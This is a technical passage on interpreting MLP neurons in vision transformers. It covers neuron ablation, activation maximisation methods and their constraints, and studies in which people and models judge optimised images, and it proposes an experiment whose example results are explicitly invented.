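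A fairly simple experiment would be to set the 20 value vectors best aligned with "barn spider" to zero, and compare the result with removing 20 other vectors from the same layers whose lengths and typical coefficients are similar. If accuracy fell equally for all spiders, the vectors would matter for recognising spiders but not for telling one kind from another. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so one changed prediction shifts a class's accuracy by two percentage points. The experiment should therefore also record the class scores.

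A narrower edit could test the preference for one class over a related one while leaving the neuron's other effects in place. Let d be the difference between the two class prototypes, scaled to length one. The edited value vector is

v′ = v − (v·d)·d

In the earlier three-dimensional example, the value vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) favours the collie over the tabby. The edit changes it to (0.78, 0.26, 0), and the edited vector adds 0.78 to both scores per unit of coefficient. The neuron still promotes both animals over bananas, but no longer favours the collie. If the network then confused more collies with tabbies, this would be direct evidence that it uses the value vector to tell them apart.

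## Computing images that switch a value vector on

Removing a neuron can show whether the network uses its value vector, but not which patterns in an image activate the neuron. Activation maximisation is a way to look for such patterns by computing an image that raises the neuron's coefficient as far as possible. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the image changes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces the technique to a 2009 paper on shallow networks.

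### The algorithm

The version below comes from *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), the first broad study of such images for the inner neurons of vision transformers. The paper applies it to ViT-B/16 and dozens of other models.

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Make eight copies. Shift each copy by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, rescale and offset its colours by random amounts, and add noise to every pixel.
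3. Run the copies through the network and add up the neuron's coefficients at all image tokens.
4. Subtract a smoothness penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels.
5. Compute the gradient of the result with respect to the pixels of the original image, and change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it.
6. Return to step 2 with new random alterations, and stop after 400 steps.

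For neuron j, the quantity to maximise is therefore

Σ_k [ Σ_i m_ij(a_k(I)) − λ · TV(a_k(I)) ]

where a_k(I) is the k-th altered copy of image I, i runs over the image tokens, TV is the total variation (the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels), and λ is 0.00005. The step size falls from 0.1 to zero during the run. The standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.5 to zero, so the last steps work on almost clean copies. One image takes at most 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

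A fixed number of steps does not guarantee a high coefficient. The experimenter should therefore run the finished image through the network without alterations and compare its coefficient with those of photographs. Gradient ascent also finds only a local maximum. If a neuron responds to both spiders and drums, one random start may lead to spiders and another to drums, so a single image can show only one of the two.

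### Why unconstrained ascent produces noise

Without the alterations and the penalty, the result usually looks like coloured grain. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 adjustable numbers, three for each pixel. For a small change δ, the coefficient changes by about

Σ_p g_p · δ_p

where g_p is the gradient for number p. If no number may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving every number by ε in the direction of its own gradient. The coefficient then rises by ε · Σ_p |g_p|. With an average gradient of 0.001 and an ε of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, that is an increase of 1.5. Each change is tiny, but together they have a large effect. Nothing in the formula rewards neighbouring pixels for changing together, as they would have to do to form an edge or an object.

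The same calculation produces adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a model give the wrong answer. Zhu and Cangelosi started from a photograph of a ladybird and took 30 steps towards the class "monarch butterfly". No pixel value changed by more than 5% of its range, and the picture still looked like a ladybird, but ViT-B/16 classified it as a butterfly. The changes formed a faint grid, possibly because the model cuts images into patches. So an image can greatly raise a class score without showing the class.

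Researchers therefore add constraints, each of which rules out some unnatural images but also affects the result in ways unrelated to the neuron.

| Constraint | What it suppresses | What it can add or hide |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | Grain | Adds smooth surfaces and weakens real edges and fine textures |
| Random shifts | Patterns that work in only one position | Adds repeated patterns and hides a preference for one position |
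| Random colour changes | Patterns that depend on exact colours | Hides a preference for one colour |
| Random crops | Patterns that work at only one size | Adds copies of the pattern in several sizes |
| Fixed balance of coarse and fine detail | Too much fine detail | Adds the balance of an average photograph |
| Matching to reference photographs | Activations that photographs do not produce | Adds content from those photographs |
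| Image generator | Anything unlike the generator's training images | Adds complete objects and realistic scenes |

Random shifts, for example, would hide the fact that the corner detector described earlier responds only when an L-shaped corner fits inside a single patch. The optimiser could fill the image with corners so that some fit after every shift. A viewer would correctly conclude that the unit responds to corners, but would not learn that their position within the patch matters.

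Generators cause the greatest difficulty. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, argue that one cannot separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study. The starting image can cause a similar problem. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises sparse autoencoder features of an image generator. It starts from a picture that the generator made while the feature was artificially strengthened, so the picture may show a recognisable object before the ascent begins.

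### Four objectives for one value vector

Even with the same constraints, different objectives can produce very different images for the same value vector. Let s_ij be the coefficient before GELU, so that

s_ij = x_i·k_j + a_j and m_ij = GELU(s_ij)

The table compares four objectives on the invented neuron whose key responds to mown grass and whose value vector promotes tennis balls. The last column gives the image expected from each objective, not a measured result.

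| Objective | Formula | What raises it | Expected image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient before GELU at one token | s_ij | A match with the key at that token | Mown grass in one place |
| Coefficient summed over tokens | Σ_i m_ij | A match with the key at any token | Mown grass everywhere |
| Projection of the residual stream on the value vector | Σ_i x_i·v_j | Anything that writes in the direction of v_j | Rackets, balls, perhaps a court |
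| Class score | e_c·LN(x_CLS) | Anything that supports the class | Tennis balls |

Only the first two objectives isolate the key, although they still depend on the earlier layers that produce x_i. Maximising m can fail for neurons that are almost always inactive, because GELU reaches its minimum at s of about −0.75 and rises slowly towards zero as s decreases further. At s = −2, its slope is −0.085, so gradient ascent on m makes s more negative and moves the neuron further from switching on. Maximising s avoids this problem because its gradient points towards larger s whatever the starting value.

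Summing over tokens favours weak patterns that fill the image over strong ones that appear once. A spider in one patch might give a coefficient of 3 there and zero elsewhere, for a total of 3. A vaguely spider-like texture with a coefficient of 0.1 at all 196 image tokens gives 19.6. The optimiser will produce the texture, even if the neuron mostly helps the network recognise single spiders. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that early features of vision transformers often activate in only a few patches of an image, and sometimes in just one. For such a unit, the objective should use one token or the highest coefficient. For a neuron in block 12 of ViT-B/16, it should use the coefficient at [CLS], because the other tokens can no longer affect the prediction.

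The projection on the value vector has a different problem. After the MLP layer has added its output, token i has the projection

x_i·v_j = m_ij · |v_j|² + (everything else in x_i)·v_j

Suppose all value vectors have length one and neuron j has a coefficient of 2, so it contributes 2 to the projection onto v_j. If ten other neurons also have coefficients of 2, and their value vectors each have a similarity of 0.3 to v_j, together they contribute 6. The optimiser can therefore reach a high projection while neuron j stays off. The image would then show what moves the network's state in the direction of v_j, but not what activates neuron j.

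Zhu and Cangelosi used an objective of this kind on layers 1 to 5 of ViT-B/16, maximising single coordinates of the residual stream summed over all tokens. The images showed dots, lines and stripes in the first two layers, and larger, more complex arrangements by layer 5. Any neuron whose value vector has a nonzero entry at a coordinate can change that coordinate, so these images do not describe any particular neuron. Ghiasi and colleagues note that images for the same coordinate in different layers can look alike, because the residual stream carries the coordinate's value from layer to layer.

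The class score combines the contributions of all value vectors. It is a useful comparison because it shows what the method can produce when the target certainly concerns a class. Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the raw score instead of the probability, because the optimiser can raise a probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. However, the raw score can rise while another class's score rises further.

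### Recognisable images for MLP neurons, noise for attention

Ghiasi and colleagues obtained recognisable images for neurons in the MLP layers of ViT-B/16, using the coefficients after GELU. Images for early layers mostly show edges and textures, while those for deeper layers show parts of objects and then whole objects. Next to each image, the researchers put the photographs that activate the neuron most, with a map of its coefficient at each patch. The image for one neuron in layer 5 looks like gravel. The photograph that activates it most shows a lizard on a pebbly road, and the coefficient is high on the pebbles and low on the lizard. Another neuron, in layer 6, responds to grass with snow and is inactive on the wolf standing in it.

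Both neurons respond to surroundings, but counting image labels might have linked them to lizards and wolves. Optimised images and coefficient maps can correct that mistake. They do not show whether the neurons' value vectors promote lizards, wolves or anything else, and the study did not test this by projecting the vectors onto the classes.

Sometimes the photographs instead show that the optimised image is only one example of something broader. For one neuron in CLIP, the image shows a crowd of people, but the photographs show many copies of various objects, so "crowd" would be too narrow a description. For another, the image shows skulls and tombstones, while the photographs also include bloody weapons and zombies.

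The published images are selected examples, and Ghiasi and colleagues do not report what share of the neurons gave recognisable images. A year later, Fel and colleagues wrote that methods without a learned generator still failed on large models, including vision transformers. However, their measurements covered class scores and older recipes, not the recipe that Ghiasi and colleagues used for MLP neurons.

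The same procedure gave noise-like patterns for the queries, keys and values of attention layers, both early and deep. The network computes these "values" with the columns of W_V, which Vilas and colleagues call keys. The procedure therefore failed to show which patterns would switch attention value vectors on, leaving aside the attention weights.

Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that attention layers pack too many features into 768 numbers, whereas an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons to spread them over. Another possible explanation is the missing activation function. Without one, as described earlier, one can rotate the keys and value vectors within an attention head without changing what the network does. A single key may therefore be an arbitrary mixture of patterns, which need not correspond to anything recognisable. Testing a network with only 768 neurons in each MLP layer could help to distinguish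 the two explanations. If its neurons still gave recognisable images, layer width would be a poor explanation.

### Later methods and what they gained

Fel and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs with images that a standard method from 2017 had computed for the class scores of a vision transformer. The computed images contained far more fine detail. To prevent this, the researchers used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. People recognise objects mainly by phase. Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO) therefore fixes the magnitudes and changes only the phases:

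I = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r contains the average magnitudes of ImageNet photographs, φ contains the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The method needs only two kinds of alteration, random noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

Fel and colleagues tested the images on six other classifiers. When the images were optimised for the class scores of a standard vision transformer, these classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 84% of the MACO images and 25% to 62% of the images from the 2017 method, depending on the classifier.

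This gain in recognisability came with a lower class score in their tests on FlexiViT, another vision transformer. The full method reached an average score of 5.12. Without the random crops and a mask that hides unimportant regions, the score was 8.18, and without the noise as well it was 11.7. Each removal also moved the images further from real photographs of the class. The constraints thus roughly halved the quantity the method is supposed to maximise. A convincing image for a value vector may likewise have a modest coefficient.

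*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of about 50 reference photographs, instead of maximising activations. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three places in the new image, and the sorted activations of the references average 0, 2 and 4. The method matches the two sets by rank, so the targets are 4, 0 and 2. It then changes the image to reduce the mean squared difference, which starts at 1. The activations can occur anywhere in the image, but a pattern repeated twenty times would produce more high activations than the references have.

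The references for a class are random photographs of that class. The table shows how often ViT-L/16 and a separate CLIP model recognised the intended class in the images computed for ViT-L/16.

| Images | Recognised by ViT-L/16 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Method from 2017 | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | not given | 64.8% |

The improvement is large, but much of it may come from the reference photographs. VITAL's loss for a class image does not include the class score. An image for "barn spider" is optimised to match the activation statistics of 50 photographs that people have labelled "barn spider", so we should expect it to look like one. VITAL is therefore a good way to picture what the network detects in photographs of a class, but its images are weak evidence about what a particular class prototype or value vector contains.

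For an inner neuron, the references are the photograph patches that activate it most, and the method weights other activations by their relevance to the neuron. If a neuron responds to animals' ears, this weighting helps keep the grass behind the animals out of the image. For 90 neurons of ResNet50, a convolutional network, Görgün and colleagues compared the neuron's activation on each computed image with its activation on the 50 ImageNet photographs that activate it most. On average, a VITAL image had the higher activation in 56% of comparisons, and a MACO image in only 26%, even though MACO tries to maximise the activation.

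These measurements do not cover MLP neurons in vision transformers. Görgün and colleagues tested vision transformers only on classes and left a relevance method designed for transformers to future work. Fel and colleagues show images for inner channels of FlexiViT, but their scores apply only to classes. Zhu and Cangelosi compared images by inspection alone. For the class "ladybug", ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks produced red and black spots, but the ViT-B/16 image was more diffuse and had less distinct boundaries.

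Work from 2026 has moved towards generators while trying to limit their influence. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* argues that hand-made constraints can introduce outside biases. It also criticises methods that describe a unit in a text prompt for an image generator, because the description loses information, especially for units inside the network. It proposes EnergyDPS to avoid this loss.

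An unusually high activation can also be misleading. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, ran gradient ascent through a 40-layer vision transformer and a second model that predicts brain activity from it. For a brain region that responds to faces, the computed images produced about four times the predicted response to a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent regard these images as exaggerated stimuli, not typical examples. It is therefore useful to compare a computed image's activation with the neuron's range on photographs. If the activation is far below that range, the optimisation has not found a strong pattern, and if it is far above, the image may show something that never appears in the network's inputs in practice.

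### Picturing what a component writes

When the target is a neuron, all the methods so far leave out the value vector. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) instead visualises a component's output, using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. Its method, the Diffusion Steering Lens, works with the image half of a large CLIP model, whose output vectors the generator Kandinsky 2.2 can turn into pictures.

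The method first runs a photograph and an image of random noise through CLIP. Let x be the output of the chosen component for the photograph and x* its output for the noise. The method replaces the component's output with

x_new = x* + α · (x − x*)

where α is 100. It sets the outputs of all later attention heads and MLP layers to the values they had for the noise image, so that they cannot react to the change. Finally, the generator turns CLIP's output vector into a picture in 25 steps. The amplification matters: at low values of α the pictures were noisy, and above 10 they became stable.

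An older method, Diffusion Lens, passes an internal state to the generator without amplifying it. In the same CLIP model, the pictures it made from the residual stream began to resemble the photograph around layer 30 of 48. The pictures it made from single attention heads mostly resembled one another and not the photograph.

Takatsuki and colleagues tested their method by removing attention heads. In one test, removing heads whose pictures resembled the photograph tended to change CLIP's output more than removing other heads did. Some removals had little effect, probably because later layers compensated. In a second test, they placed an object, such as a flower, over a photograph and asked a separate vision-language model which heads' pictures showed mainly the object. Removing those heads one after another moved CLIP's output back towards that of the original photograph. This worked better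 than removing random heads from the same layers, and almost as well as choosing heads by their measured effect on the output. The study used only eight photographs and tested attention heads, not MLP neurons.

Applying the method to one MLP neuron would have an interesting consequence. The neuron's output is m·v for the photograph and m*·v for the noise, so

x_new = (m* + α · (m − m*)) · v

This is a multiple of the same value vector for every photograph. With m = 2 and m* = 0, it is 200·v. The picture should therefore depend on the photograph mainly through the sign of m − m*, and could serve as a picture of the value vector. Together with an optimised image for the key, it would show both sides of the neuron, which for the invented neuron are mown grass and something like a tennis ball.

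One obstacle is that a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels has no generator that can take its output as input, so someone would have to train one. Another is that the Diffusion Steering Lens holds later attention heads fixed. In the CLIP models that Gandelsman and colleagues studied, and Takatsuki and colleagues did not, MLP neurons act mostly through those heads, so the lens would miss most of such a neuron's effect. Letting the heads vary would include that effect, but would also mix in whatever the later layers do with it.

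The generator also adds content. If a value vector promotes four-legged animals in general, the generator still has to draw a particular animal with a particular coat in a particular place. Takatsuki and colleagues warn that it can introduce artefacts and that the amplification may change what a representation contains. Repeating the last stage with different random noise would help separate the generator's contribution from the vector's. Details that change between pictures come from the generator, but details that stay the same may also come from it. Images made from random vectors of the same length as v would show which details the generator tends to add whatever the vector.

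### An experiment on keys and classes

No published study appears to have selected value vectors by their alignment with a class and then computed images for their keys, so the following design is a proposal. It uses ViT-B/16 and the MLP layer of block 11, which is the last MLP layer whose output at the image tokens can reach [CLS].

The experimenter first subtracts the average prototype, so that directions common to all classes do not count, and then finds the best-aligned value vector for each class. From these, the experimenter chooses 100 different vectors that cover animals, tools, food and other groups, each with a similarity well above 0.2, the level that chance could plausibly produce. It is also worth checking that each vector promotes the same class after the attention heads of block 12, because the output of block 11 still has to pass through them.

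The experiment then needs four sets of targets:

| Target | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Keys of the aligned value vectors | 100 | Whether their images show the promoted class |
| Keys of random value vectors from the same layer | 100 | Whether alignment makes a difference |
| Random vectors in place of keys | 100 | What the constraints and earlier layers produce by themselves |
| Class scores of the 100 classes | 100 | Whether the method can show these classes at all |

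The keys of the random value vectors should be active on photographs about as often and as strongly as the keys in the first set. Otherwise, a difference between the two sets might only mean that rarely active neurons are easier to visualise. The random vectors in the third set should have the same mean and spread as real keys.

The experimenter should optimise the coefficient before GELU, once at a single token and once averaged over all image tokens. The average avoids the switched-off region of GELU, though it still favours patterns that fill the image. The experimenter should fix the constraints before seeing any results and use the same ones for every target. Photographs of the promoted class must not serve as starting images or references, because they would introduce that class into the image.

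Two objectives and five random starts for each of the 400 targets give 4,000 images. The two objectives are the same for a class score, so those targets get ten starts each. At 90 seconds per image, the images take about 100 hours on one graphics card. For every image of a key, the experimenter records the coefficient and compares it with those of the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly. An image with a much lower coefficient should count as a failure of the optimisation, not as evidence that the key is unrelated to the class. The experimenter should report the share of failures for each set, since omitting them without saying so could favour one set over another.

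People or other models then judge which class each image shows, without knowing which value vector it belongs to. For an aligned value vector, their choice is compared with the class it promotes most. The same comparison works for a random value vector, which also has a top class, even if the similarity is weak. Randomly reassigning the promoted classes among the images gives the rate of agreement expected by chance. This control needs no new images, because the images do not depend on the value vectors.

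If judges recognised the promoted class for 40 of the 100 aligned value vectors and 20 of the 100 random ones, the difference would be about three standard errors. That would be good evidence that value vectors pointing strongly to a class tend to have keys that respond to it. If the two rates were equal and well above chance, that would mean that keys and value vectors match, but that stronger alignment does not predict a better match.

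If neither set showed the promoted classes, the interpretation would depend on the images for the class scores. If those were also unrecognisable, the method would have failed, and the experiment would provide no evidence about the keys. If they clearly showed the classes, the keys probably respond to something else. Images of webs, water or mown grass would suggest that the network uses these surroundings or parts as signs of the class. An experimenter could test this by adding them to photographs and measuring the coefficient.

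## Testing whether the images show the class, with people and with other models

A high coefficient for an optimised image shows that the optimisation worked, since its goal was to raise that coefficient. People may still not see the class, such as a spider, in the image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes images that fail to activate a unit from images that people can't make sense of. The coefficient measures only activation, so testing whether an image shows a class requires a judge that had no part in the optimisation.

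The network under study is a poor test of whether an image computed for one of its classes shows that class. Görgün and colleagues report an extreme case for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. ConvNeXt assigned every image made by an older method, plug-in inversion, to the intended class, but CLIP recognised that class in only 2.0% of them, compared with 65.7% of real photographs. Their own method computes an image from a set of reference photographs. When they added 20 photographs of other things to the set, the resulting images became worse, and CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but the network still recognised 99.9% of them.

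### Experiments in which people predict activations

Most experiments with people do not ask which class an image shows. They ask whether the image helps someone predict what activates a unit.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether optimised images help people predict what activates a unit in Inception V1, a convolutional network. They treated the average activation of each channel as one unit. Ten participants saw reference images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. They were right in 82% of trials with optimised reference images and in 92% with photographs, where guessing gives 50%. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures with a single reference image were 65% and 73%. Experts did no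 better than lay people, and units that look especially clear in publications did not give significantly better results than random ones. The reference photographs may have had an advantage because the images participants had to judge were also photographs.

Participants in this experiment did not have to name what the images showed. A participant who noticed orange curves in the reference images could correctly pick the photograph with orange curves without knowing whether the curves belonged to a basketball or a goldfish.

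One claimed advantage of optimised images is that they isolate the feature that causes the activation, whereas a photograph of a spider usually shows the web as well. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim on the same network. The researchers made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a square, placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. They were right in 68% of trials with optimised images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. So the optimised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. This task is closer to the question about value vectors, because someone who knows that a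 neuron responds to webs can predict that covering the spider will matter little. But it still tests understanding of the key, and participants did not name a class.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the task of choosing between two photographs to nine networks, including a ViT-B and the vision transformer of a CLIP model. The study tested 84 random units per network, which in the transformers came from the MLP layers. With photographs as references, participants chose correctly in about 80% of trials for every network. They did no better on larger models or on models trained on more data. Optimised images helped participants less than photographs did for every network tested with both.

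Those networks did not include the vision transformers. The researchers rejected the method of Ghiasi and colleagues because it adds strong noise to the image, which they consider little better than a random search, and because the images became unintelligible without the noise. Their objection concerns how the method finds an image, but an image that strongly activates the neuron without added noise is still evidence about the key. Because of their decision, the largest experiment of this kind has no results for optimised images of vision transformer neurons.

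The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. The two photographs in each trial came from the extremes of a unit's activations. For two convolutional networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from slightly less extreme positions, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply, and with optimised images it was close to chance. The participants had learnt to recognise the few images that activated a unit most strongly. That may be enough for a neuron that fires on one image in 200, but it is little help in understanding the neuron's weaker responses.

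Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another weakness in the task. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants were still right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, when guessing would give 50%, because they could see which images activate the unit weakly and rule out the photograph that resembled these. In the 2023 results, ResNet50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%, but the vision transformer's score is further above its baseline.

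Their main experiment used sparse autoencoder features from the last part of six vision transformers. Participants saw an optimised image for a feature, nine photographs that activate it and maps of where it is active. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature, and others described it in a sentence, so nobody had to choose between two images. After excluding inattentive participants, the researchers analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median click score was 86 for the supervised ViT-B/16 and between 71 and 80 for four newer models of similar size that learnt without class labels, including CLIP and DINOv2.

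The written descriptions come closer to naming a class. The experiment used a CLIP model to compare each description with the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active. The median similarity was between 0.25 and 0.27, depending on the model being studied, compared with 0.19 for descriptions of other features. But the experiment scored the descriptions against photographs that activate the feature, not against any class that the feature promotes. Participants also saw the optimised image and the photographs together, so the result does not show how much the optimised image contributed. Their confidence was not a reliable guide either, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks and the least agreement between descriptions.

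### Replacing the participants with a computed score

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units of Inception V1 on people would cost about 25,000 dollars, and a ViT-B/16 has five times as many MLP neurons. In *Measuring per-unit interpretability at scale without humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the choice between two photographs by replacing the participant with a computed measure of how similar two images look. According to Colin and colleagues, the automated scores correlate with those of people, and most of the differences they show between models come from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

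*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces similar scores for how clear a unit's example images are and how many unrelated things they show. The researchers checked these scores in user studies, where the scores often did better at the tasks than the participants. Vision transformers usually scored lower than the better convolutional networks.

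Scores of this kind could help choose which of the 36,864 MLP neurons to study, but they can't establish that an image shows a class. A neuron that responds only to mown grass would get an excellent score for clarity, even if its value vector promotes tennis balls.

### Experiments in which people name what they see

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people what optimised images show, in a study with three parts. In the first part, participants saw a class name and rated how well several images fitted it, from 1 to 5. The researchers acknowledge that the name gives the answer away, since someone who has just read "espresso" will look for a cup. In the second part, participants compared images for inner neurons with photographs that activate those neurons. Participants saw an image without any hint only in the third part, where they described it in a word or short phrase.

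A language model then measured how similar each description was to the true class name. The median similarity for VITAL, the researchers' own method, was more than 0.2 higher than for the methods they compared it with. At the lowest 5% of images, VITAL's similarity was still nearly 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others. These scores measure similarity rather than the rate of correct answers, so "cup of coffee" should score well for espresso, but "cup of tea" might too.

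Asking people to name the class shown in an image is the right kind of test, but VITAL's results concern images computed for class scores, not value vectors. Each participant named the class of nine images, and VITAL computes its images from photographs of the class that people then have to recognise. No published study appears to have tested whether people can name the class in images computed for the keys of value vectors.

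Such a study would have to withhold information that interpretability researchers normally provide. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that features became much easier to interpret when the display included the most active patch and the class of the photograph. This helps people describe features, but in a naming test it would give away the answer.

### What other models can judge

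Models can classify thousands of images at little cost, but they also assign the intended class to some images that people do not recognise. The kinds of mistakes vary with the test used.

| Test | What it measures | Example of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained classifier | Which of its classes the image resembles most | Orange and black blotches count as a monarch butterfly, but a person sees printed fabric |
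| Image-text model | Which class name fits the image best | An image of calm water counts as a gondola, because "water" is not on the list |
| Transfer to a matching neuron in another network | Whether the pattern also activates that neuron | A fine grid activates both neurons, but a person sees only noise |

A classifier's answer is more convincing when the classifier has less in common with the network under study. A second vision transformer trained on ImageNet has learnt from the same photographs and may use the same textures as shortcuts. The results that Fel and colleagues obtained with six other classifiers therefore show that their images are not peculiar to one network, but do not show how many of the images a person would recognise. The classifier's other leading answers are also worth recording. Görgün and colleagues describe an image computed with MACO for the class "Maltese dog".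 ResNet50 gave "silky terrier" a probability of 41% and "coral reef" 20%. The first answer suggests that the image shows small dogs in general, and the second suggests that part of it is an artefact.

To classify the images with CLIP, they averaged its text vectors over 80 phrasings of each class name. CLIP was trained on captions instead of ImageNet labels, which makes it a more independent test. Its results can differ greatly from those of the network under study. CLIP recognised 17.5% of the MACO images for ViT-L/32, more than four times its rate for ViT-L/16, even though ViT-L/32 recognised fewer of its own images than ViT-L/16 did.

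CLIP always returns the best match from the names it is given, even if none of them fits. Adding names such as "calm water", "mown grass" and "spider web" lets it match an image to a setting or a part instead of an animal or object. The test is not independent if CLIP also guided the optimisation of the images, or if the value vectors come from a CLIP model.

A transfer test starts by finding, in a separately trained network, a neuron that is active on the same photographs as the original neuron. If the optimised image activates this second neuron about as strongly as the photographs that activate it most, the image probably shows a pattern that both networks learnt. That pattern may still be grass or water, so the test is evidence about the key, not the class. False positives are more likely if both networks cut images into patches of the same size, because a pattern that fits the patch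 grid may activate both neurons.

When people and a model disagree about which class an image shows, the model may be right. Many people could not tell a barn spider from a garden spider in a photograph, let alone in an optimised image. Testing both people and the model on real photographs shows how much of their disagreement comes from such gaps in knowledge.

### Scoring the combined experiment

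The experiment proposed in the previous section computes images for the keys of 100 value vectors aligned with a class, the keys of 100 random value vectors, 100 random vectors in place of keys, and 100 class scores. For each target, the experimenter shows the judges the image with the highest coefficient or score, whatever it looks like. The judges write down what they see and then choose from ten class names:

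- the class that the value vector promotes most
- three classes of a similar kind, such as other spiders
- three classes of a different kind that often appear in the same setting
- three unrelated classes

A random vector used in place of a key has no value vector, so its images are shown with the list of names from one of the aligned vectors. If judges choose the "promoted" class for these images more than 10% of the time, the names must be influencing their choices, for instance because that class is more familiar than the others. This control has the same purpose as the uninformative reference images in the experiment by Colin and colleagues.

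Two further controls use photographs. Those of the promoted class show how well judges know the names, and those that activate the neuron most show whether the key responds to the class at all. A complete photograph would be misleading here, as the earlier example of the lizard on pebbles showed. A condition from Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 study helps with this. They blurred everything in the photograph except the region that matters most to the unit, which they found by covering one place after another.

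Here is an invented result, in percent of answers. The last column is for an image-text model that chooses from the same ten names.

| What the judges see | Promoted class | Similar kind | Same setting | Unrelated | Model chooses promoted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the promoted class | 80 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 90 |
| Images for class scores | 58 | 26 | 8 | 8 | 74 |
| Images for keys of aligned value vectors | 31 | 38 | 16 | 15 | 52 |
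| Photographs that activate those keys most | 47 | 36 | 10 | 7 | 60 |
| Images for keys of random value vectors | 13 | 31 | 29 | 27 | 14 |
| Photographs that activate those keys most | 15 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 17 |
| Images for random vectors in place of keys | 12 | 29 | 30 | 29 | 12 |
| Pure guessing | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

People recognise the class in 80% of photographs, so we shouldn't expect them to do much better with optimised images. When they are wrong, they mostly choose a similar class, which suggests that they don't know the finer distinctions. They recognise the class in 58% of the class-score images, so the method can show these classes, although it loses some of what makes them recognisable.

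People choose the promoted class for 31% of the images for the aligned value vectors. The baseline is 12%, the rate when random vectors replace the keys, which is slightly above the 10% expected from pure guessing. The rate for random value vectors is 13%, so their images show no sign of the promoted class. The difference of 18 percentage points between aligned and random value vectors is about three standard errors if each value vector counts as one observation. Counting every answer separately would overstate the certainty of the result, because ten people who look at the same image do not provide ten independent tests.

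People identify the promoted class in 47% of cases from the photographs that most activate the aligned keys, and in 31% from the optimised images. Some of these keys therefore respond to the class even though their optimised images do not show it clearly. If the percentages were reversed, the constraints or an image generator might have added the class to the optimised images.

The model chooses the promoted class for 52% of the aligned images, 21 points more than people do. The gap is only 10 points on photographs of the class, so people's weaker knowledge of the class names may not explain all of the difference. The experimenter should look at the images that only the model recognises and read how people described them. If the descriptions mention "stripes" or "fur", the model probably classified those images by texture.

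### When the image shows a group or a setting

Which wrong answers the judges choose matters as much as how many answers they get right. Suppose about half the judges recognise only the general kind of thing and pick at random among the four matching names, while the rest guess. Or suppose half recognise only the setting and pick at random among the seven names that fit it. These invented cases would give the following percentages.

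| What the images show | Promoted class | Similar kind | Same setting | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class itself, in some images | 31 | 38 | 16 | 15 |
| Only the group | 17 | 52 | 16 | 15 |
| Only the setting | 12 | 37 | 36 | 15 |

Judges avoid the unrelated names equally well in all three cases. If the list had contained the promoted class and nine unrelated ones, images that show only the group or only the setting would have scored more than 50%, because only the promoted class would have fitted. The choice of wrong answers can therefore determine the result.

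Whether an image that shows only a group of classes counts as a failure depends on the value vector. Value vector 40 of ViT-B/32 promotes wolf spiders, garden spiders and barn spiders together. An image that people recognise as "some kind of spider" shows everything these three classes have in common, and the vector may contain no more than that. Weighting each answer by the vector's static score for the chosen class allows for this. If the scores were 0.40 for the wolf spider and 0.38 for the garden spider, the answer "garden spider" would get 95% of full marks. If a vector promoted the barn spider far above all other spiders, the same answer would score very little, and an image of a generic spider would show only part of what the vector does.

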